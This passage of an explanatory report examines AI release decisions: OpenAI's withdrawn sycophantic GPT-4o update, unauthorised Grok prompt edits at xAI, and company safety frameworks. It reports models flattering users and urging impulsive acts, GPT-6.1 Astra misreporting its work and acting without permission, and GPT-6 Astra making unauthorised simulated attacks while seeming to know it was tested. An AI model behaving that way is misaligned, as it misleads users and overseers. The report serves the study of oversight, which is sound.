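The FTC's proposed new order would help with this problem by requiring Meta to list product changes, other than mere code fixes, and record why each one did or did not merit a privacy review. A similar list for the present system would record why each project did not get human review. The entry for Reconnect might read "uses existing data only", and an assessor could then ask what the feature does with that data.

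## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Meta's automated reviews can go wrong when a risky change looks routine to the team that made it. OpenAI made such a change in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and told users little about it. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot saw "potential" in the plan.

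Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Flattery is the mild form, but the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, three days earlier. Much of the rest of what outsiders know comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

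OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users too much, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce this. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that free users got the old model back before paying users. The update was therefore in use for four or five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

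### How the model learned to flatter

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by training it further. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score highly. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

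The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changes that are harmless individually can together reward flattery over honesty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.95. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.75. A second change that shifts another 20% of the weight to users' ratings would look just as harmless by itself. With both changes, users' ratings make up 40% of the total, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80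 to 0.74. Testing each change separately would not reveal this. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but not specifically for sycophancy.

### What the checks found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The engineers then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users clearly preferred a version that OpenAI staff came to call HH. A company that picks the most popular of several candidates will tend to pick a flattering one, unless another test penalises flattery.

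An update at that time went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
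| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

Three of the four checks favoured a launch, but they were weaker evidence than that count suggests. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also considered such ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in those tests, which had the same weakness as a reviewer who sees only what the team saw.

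The A/B test may still have measured users' preferences correctly. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated HH, but the average user may have liked it. Each person also sees only their own conversations, so someone who gets a compliment can't easily tell that the chatbot is complimenting everybody. Some people stayed very attached to GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2026), they protested when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, partly because its replacement seemed cold. In April 2025, OpenAI had good evidence of what users liked, but much less evidence of whether it was good for them.

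The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered other dangers. OpenAI tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception mainly to track its progress, and a bad result would not directly stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though flattering users was against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one by the time of this update. OpenAI also hadn't yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process.

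The remaining check was hands-on testing by experts, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The Times says this was done by the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH had felt off, and the Times describes it as too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

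Both accounts could be true. The team may have discussed sycophancy in Slack and then described it to the decision-makers as a problem with tone. If so, the decision-makers didn't get the most useful part of the warning. The Times doesn't date the Slack channel precisely, so it's hard to be sure.

### Who made the decision

OpenAI wrote that it could either hold back the update because of the testers' impressions or release it because of the good results. "In the end, we decided to launch the model," it said, calling this "the wrong call". It didn't identify the people who made the decision.

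Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update, but they don't name the person who gave the final approval either. Altman posted on X on the day of the release that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, so he knew about it by then, though he may have had no part in approving it. It isn't public who weighed the testers' objection against the numbers, or whether any executive had to sign off. OpenAI's product teams had a lot of autonomy at the time, so the launch decision may have been delegated to them, but nobody has confirmed this.

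Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. Engineers often write outage reports without blaming anyone by name, so that colleagues will be open about their mistakes. This helps them find out what went wrong, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to know who is accountable for the decision.

Whoever decided to release the update apparently knew that some testers were uneasy. When Google released Bard, by contrast, its leaders may never have learned that two reviewers wanted to stop it. By OpenAI's account, the decision-makers considered the testers' concerns and overruled them. The testers' review was advisory, and the quantitative results favored release.

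### What a vague objection is worth

A company that cancelled every update a tester disliked would cancel many good ones, so this case alone does not show that OpenAI should have trusted its testers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 updates with good test results are bad, and that testers object to 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. They would then object to 6 bad updates and 18 good ones, so three out of four objections would be wrong. Cancelling all 24 would be worthwhile only if a bad update did more than three times as much harm as a good one did good.

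OpenAI could have waited a week to find out what was bothering the testers, although it presented the choice as launching the update or withholding it. Suppose that a week's delay reduces a good update's value by 5%, and that a week of investigation exposes half of the bad updates. Delaying the 18 good updates then loses the value of 0.9 good updates, and the investigation stops 3 of the 6 bad ones. The delay is worthwhile if a bad update does more than 0.3 times as much harm as a good one does good, ignoring the cost of the investigation and any good updates that OpenAI wrongly rejects because of it.

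A simple investigation would have been enough. Somebody could have given HH and the existing model the same 50 terrible business ideas and counted how many each one praised. If HH had praised 40 and the existing model 15, say, OpenAI would have had a number to weigh against the A/B test instead of only a feeling.

### Whether an executive's approval would have helped

An executive reviewing HH would have seen good test scores, an enthusiastic response from users and no failed safety test. The only evidence against releasing it was that some colleagues thought the model felt slightly off. Most executives with only this information would probably have approved HH, as the uninformed superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

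The best argument for a senior reviewer is that a leader who connected the testers' unease with emails the company was receiving from users might have delayed the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 people began writing to Altman and other leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. Altman passed the emails on to some of his deputies to investigate, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this drew the company's attention to the new behaviour. But Altman had seen the emails and still praised the model's personality in his post on the day of release, so requiring his signature as well would probably not have changed anything.

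A test for sycophancy would have helped much more, because the problem would have shown up in the results that people already took seriously. A rule that gave the testers' objections some force would also have helped much more. The Model Behavior team had what Bain's scheme calls an "input" role, whereas an "agree" role would have let it hold the update until someone had dealt with its concerns.

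Such a veto has drawbacks. Much of the team's work is a matter of taste, and an engineer whose update improves maths and coding could reasonably resent losing weeks to an objection nobody can define. The Model Behavior team had also spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so it might not have noticed when ChatGPT became too warm. A limited veto would avoid some of these problems. For example, the team could delay an update for a week without giving a precise reason, but would need evidence to delay it longer.

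### Pressure for growth

It's also possible that better information would have made little difference, because OpenAI badly wanted more people to use ChatGPT. The share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025, and HH did well on it.

Training on users' preferences had already helped increase the number of daily users. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2025) quotes someone who had worked on GPT-4o describing the increase as a "wow" bump. According to passages quoted in ziyunli's notes on the article, ChatGPT showed people two answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o that trained heavily on user signals did not improve much on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning, but users liked the model.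 Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

Turley rejects the idea that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot. In an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *Nick Turley*, he called the April behaviour a bug and said OpenAI's business gave it no incentive to keep people in the product for long. ChatGPT made its money from subscriptions at the time, so an hour of idle chat earned OpenAI nothing extra. But Turley also said that retention, or whether people are still using ChatGPT months later, was "the thing we look at". A chatbot can improve retention by being useful or by flattering people, and you can't tell which from the retention figure alone. His point about time spent doesn't really answer the worry about HH, because HH did well on how often people came back.

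OpenAI withdrew the update, HH, within days, even though it had done well in tests with users. This is some evidence that engagement didn't always come first. By then, though, the complaints were public and keeping the update would have been embarrassing.

The pressure continued after the withdrawal. In October 2025, when Turley declared the "code orange", he told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman's "code red" memo called for "better use of user signals". According to the Journal, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

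These later memos can't show why somebody approved HH in April. But they weaken the case for requiring executives to approve releases, because executives under pressure to increase daily use have at least as much reason as the product team to trust a popular update. If the pressure came from executives, giving them the decision would not have removed it.

### The version that OpenAI restored

Withdrawing the update meant choosing which version people would use next. OpenAI went back to an update from late March that staff called GG, which had some of the same sycophancy. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the improvements in maths, science and coding that GG had made over earlier versions.

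The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, which is too short to explain most of these cases. The Times' account suggests that ChatGPT remained sycophantic through the spring and summer, and its default model became clearly less validating only in August, with GPT-5. It's hard to tell how many of the crises a different model would have prevented. Still, the decision to restore GG may have mattered more than the decision to release HH, and it has received much less attention.

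This also limits what a quick rollback can do. The system dealt well with the fault everyone was complaining about, but did little about a weaker version that users had already got used to.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second post, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release. It also committed to blocking launches because of testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. It would test for sycophancy and, in some cases, offer interested users an early trial. OpenAI wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to explain small updates better.

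OpenAI added tests after withdrawing the update. Turley said in August 2025 that the company now measured sycophancy with every release. In the system card for GPT-5, a public document on the model's safety testing, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update on users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says this work cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025) reported that OpenAI created tests for mental health and emotional reliance with that update, and used such tests on GPT-5.1 in November.

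OpenAI has also explained some small changes more openly. In early 2026, for example, it reported in its release notes that it had accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI will let test results stop a launch came on 28 September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in both respects and not reliable enough to release.

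*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that the cancellation hurt OpenAI, since it came the day before the company's DevDay event and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The same results might not have stopped the launch under the rules of early 2025, when OpenAI mostly used tests for deception to track progress.

OpenAI could also see that GPT-6.1 had got worse because it had earlier results to compare it with. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reported results from a new set of alignment tests, including one of whether the model stayed within the scope users had authorised. The testers in April 2025 had no such measurements to support them.

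GPT-6.1 is a poor test of the promise about testers' impressions. The model failed safety and alignment tests, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, so nobody had to choose between a tester's hunch and uniformly good test results. The fault was also more obviously dangerous than flattery, and the cancellation followed a summer of reports about AI agents getting out of control.

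The new behaviour tests can miss things too, so OpenAI can still be wrong about a model that passes them, much as it was with HH. It described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. But on the day that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

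OpenAI does not appear to have described a case in which testers' impressions alone stopped an update that had done well with users. Such cases may exist, but a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a minor update nobody outside knew about. Outsiders would therefore be more likely to learn about updates that were released despite testers' concerns.

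## Employee changes to Grok's instructions at xAI

OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt, which it put in place on a Sunday night. A new prompt can do damage just as quickly. In 2025, a few lines of text in the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, caused three public embarrassments. Grok answers questions on the social network X whenever a user tags it in a post, so everyone can see the results of a bad instruction.

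The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, prompt changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the one from early July. xAI also offered businesses a version without these instructions, which gave much more neutral answers.

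A company can easily change a prompt without running the tests it would run on a new model, even if the change affects the model's answers as much as a major release would.

### The instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, about a week after Grok 3's release, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its prompt. It included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Users could find the instruction because xAI deliberately let them read Grok's prompt.

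Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, said an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk had played no part. Babuschkin didn't say how long the line had been live.

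Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. According to Babuschkin, at least one person could. He said this happened because the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Software that requires a second person's approval would work from an employee's first day, before they had time to absorb the culture.

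Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, since outsiders spotted the instruction and xAI quickly deleted it. This is a kind of contingent delegation in which the public does the checking. It works only if xAI puts the instruction where outsiders can see it and someone happens to look.

### Unprompted posts about South Africa

According to xAI, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and video games.

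Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about white genocide. She told reporters that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response, because chatbots' answers usually vary and Grok's all made nearly the same points. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended, according to Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*. If she was right, a more careful version that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

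The replies had apparently stopped by the next day, and xAI explained itself that night. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full, said that somebody had "circumvented" an existing code review process for prompt changes. xAI has not said who did it or how. It promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
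- It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

### Two changes in July

The next episode began with a change xAI wanted. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI's published prompt included these lines, and the company never called them unauthorised.

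A second change followed at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. An update to other code accidentally restored old instructions, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

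The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about three in the afternoon. xAI says it noticed the posts that morning and began investigating immediately. If so, it left the bot running for at least three hours after noticing them.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", and that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update, Jewish Insider reported. If xAI evaluated this update, the tests can't have been very good, because trying the bot on a few threads that already contained extremist posts would probably have exposed the problem.

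Some people blamed the authorised lines instead, since they resemble the old ones. xAI says it found the responsible lines through experiments that included ablations (removing parts of the prompt to see what changes). On 15 July it went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which it would have been unlikely to do if its tests had shown that instruction was the cause. This is some evidence for xAI's account, but outsiders haven't seen the tests.

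In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the wording xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each one automatically when it went live.

### What a second approver can stop

Review by a second person is usually enforced through access control. The system that stores the prompt blocks each change until someone other than the change's author approves it, and the live product accepts prompt text only from that system. Without the second restriction, an employee can bypass review by editing the live prompt directly.

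A second approver would have helped with some of the 2025 changes and not others.

| Change | How it got through | Time live | Would a second approver have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring critics of Musk and Trump | An employee asked nobody | Unknown, probably a week at most | Probably |
| Raising South Africa | Somebody bypassed the review | About a day | Only if nobody could bypass the approver |
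| Old instructions revived | An update had an effect xAI didn't expect | 16 hours | Probably not |
| "Politically incorrect" answers | xAI wanted the change | Several days, then restored | No |

In the third case, a reviewer of the update might have seen only ordinary code, because the harmful sentences were already in the system. A better check would compare the model's complete prompt before and after every update, whatever the update's purpose. xAI could also test a new prompt on a small share of replies first.

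In the last case, the people in charge had already agreed, and any further approval would have come from someone who worked for them. Access control limits who can change the prompt, but xAI needed to test Grok's behaviour to find out whether a change was a good idea, as OpenAI needed to test GPT-4o for sycophancy. The Times' 41 questions would have been an easy way to start.

### Whether the employees were rogue

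The day before the South Africa posts, Musk shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses marked murdered white farmers. When X users asked Grok whether this was true, it contradicted the post. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* suspected that Musk had then changed the prompt, but said it had no proof. It also suggested that employees might have seen Grok correct their boss and decided to bias it in his favour.

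Under the second explanation, Musk did not need to give an order, because staff knew what he thought of Grok's answers from his repeated public comments. WBUR (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. A former employee told The Verge, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*).

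This case is awkward for strategic alignment, because staff who know what their leaders want may also do things that no leader would want to order openly. The employee who protected Musk and Trump from criticism in February may have been trying to do that, but nobody outside xAI knows. Employees can also misjudge what their boss wants.

Even if the people who made both changes acted alone, xAI had let a single person alter what Grok told everyone. After February, it knew this was possible. It says it had a review process by May, but someone could still get around it.

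### What happened to the remedies

xAI kept publishing prompts for a while. In November 2025 it was still regularly releasing the full text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It then seems to have stopped. By the end of May 2026 the latest change to its GitHub collection was about six months old, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects. In April Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. Perhaps xAI just left its prompts alone for six months, but that would be surprising from a company that had changed them at least three times in ten days the previous July.

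Much less is known about the promised review. In July 2025 a group of US senators and representatives wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had introduced after May (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI does not appear to have described them publicly. One of Field's sources said engineers pushed changes straight to the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He may have been describing the period before May 2025. Another source, who left in early 2026, said a lot of decisions about what to ship happened in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

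In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and users began asking Grok to undress photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. That is more than 11,000 images an hour, so the monitoring team would have noticed almost immediately if it was watching Grok's output.

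xAI still said nothing official for days. The nearest thing to an apology was a text that Grok generated because a user asked for one, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026). An individual employee told an X user that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails, Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. X's first official response came after nearly a week. It blamed users and announced no fix to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) (CSAM is child sexual abuse material).

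Grok's written instructions were also part of this dispute. They prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create such material, but they also told Grok to assume good intent and said that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. xAI had published the instructions, so outsiders could read and criticise these lines. But xAI had not updated them for two months, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*.

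xAI itself, rather than a rogue employee, loosened its rules on sexual material this time, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The change came while Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular. He promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people. In early December, the same month the editing tools reached X, three senior staff responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

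Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that xAI fixed such bugs immediately. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs and limited image generation to paying users. In January, X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make these images in the app.

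## Central safety review of the most capable models

Companies that let teams launch ordinary features usually decide centrally whether to release a model that could help cause a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company could not undo an epidemic that its model helped cause, whereas xAI could delete a bad line from Grok's prompt within hours.

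Before the companies had published frameworks for these decisions, OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make some of them jointly.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies created a Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable ones. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that they had established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required such a review. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

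Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes an April 2026 New Yorker report that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them or getting the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described it to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version without the board's prior review.

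Microsoft was supposed to get the board's approval, but it had the model and ran the search engine, so it could go ahead without that approval. xAI's review of prompt changes had the same weakness in 2025, when somebody bypassed it.

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told them it had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, didn't need the safety board's approval. When she checked, the company's top lawyer said he had not told Altman that.

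Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chairs the current board, replied that a law firm's review had found the old board did not remove Altman over product safety or the pace of development. His reply concerns why the directors removed Altman, so it doesn't settle what the safety board had approved.

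GPT-4 Turbo could reasonably be seen as a new model or as an update to one the board already knew, so it was debatable whether it needed a review. When a rule applies only above some threshold, someone has to decide the doubtful cases, and the rule works badly if that person is in a hurry to launch. Under OpenAI's current framework, a group of reviewers decides those cases.

### How OpenAI reviews a model

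Under the framework's second version, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

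A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage even if the company never released it.

| Question | Answer at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A release or update that could plausibly cross a threshold not covered by existing safeguards |
| Who assembles the evidence? | Staff, who test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards |
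| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who can overturn the decision? | The board of directors |

Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as trials in a biology laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the conditions of release.

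The review is advisory. Executives appoint the group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". In Bain's terms, its members have an "input" role, even though they examine the company's most dangerous products.

OpenAI's reviewers are still in a stronger position than the people who reviewed Bard. OpenAI promises to document the review group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. That would make it hard for a manager to remove an objection quietly, and an executive who overrules the group knows that colleagues can find out.

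The board's power to reverse a decision depends on timing. Its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, but the framework does not require a release to wait until directors have reviewed it. The board could still have a model withdrawn from ChatGPT days after its release, but a reversal would achieve very little if OpenAI had already published the model's weights.

### What the review leaves out

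OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update nine days after the date on this version of the framework. Even a perfect review under the framework would not have stopped it, because OpenAI reviews a small update only if the model's capabilities have grown unexpectedly, and flattery isn't a capability it tracks. In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion from the framework to other policies.

The size of the harm alone can't explain why the framework leaves out flattery, because a fault that gravely injured one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have injured 5,000 people. A tracked risk must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow harm that OpenAI can stop by restoring an older model would probably not meet the last requirement. Most of the launches in the earlier cases fall outside the framework for similar reasons, so product teams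 still have to deal with them through their ordinary checks.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also adds two risks, harmful manipulation (such as influence operations) and loss of control over a model. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may protect against manipulation better than testing before release.

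The second document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment, and it doesn't add another decision-maker. OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Who decides at other companies

The other large developers also keep the final decision inside the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta left it to a leadership team, Microsoft to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, and Google DeepMind to an internal governance body.

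When two people must both approve a release, they form what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, and they will block some releases that one of them alone would have approved. How many they block depends on how often they disagree. An officer who reads the same report as the chief executive and depends on them for the job may not disagree very often.

The companies also differ in how much they decide in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such a commitment takes the decision away from executives before they know how much they would lose by pausing. Without it, they have to weigh the danger of continuing against the disadvantage of falling behind, probably just after a competitor has released something impressive. The main argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take its place.

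OpenAI makes a narrower allowance for competitors. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. This last condition ties OpenAI's minimum level of protection to that of its least careful rival. If that rival cut its safeguards by half, OpenAI could cut its own by nearly as much and still meet this condition, though the others would still apply.

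### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to offer to everybody. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

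Besides choosing whether to release the model, Anthropic could therefore decide who got access, what they could use it for, and how long everyone else had to wait. Between April and June, the class of model stayed the same, but Anthropic changed the protections around it.

A head start helps defenders most at the beginning. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and the selected organisations fix a tenth of the remaining ones each week (invented figures). They fix 100 in the first week but only 39 in the tenth, because they fixed about 61% of the flaws before then. If each week of waiting is about equally bad for the public, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. The calculation assumes that outsiders can't find the flaws without the model, which becomes less likely as other companies catch up.

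The benefit also depends on whom Anthropic picks for the programme. A small company outside it gets no head start on fixing its own code, but it gains when a supplier fixes a flaw in software they both use.

It is hard to tell how dangerous an immediate general release would have been. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This partly supports Anthropic's caution, since turning a known flaw into a working attack is the step that hurts people. But a seven-month lead is a reason for a delay rather than a permanent ban, because other developers would probably reach the same capability anyway.

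### How Astra got from a warning to a release

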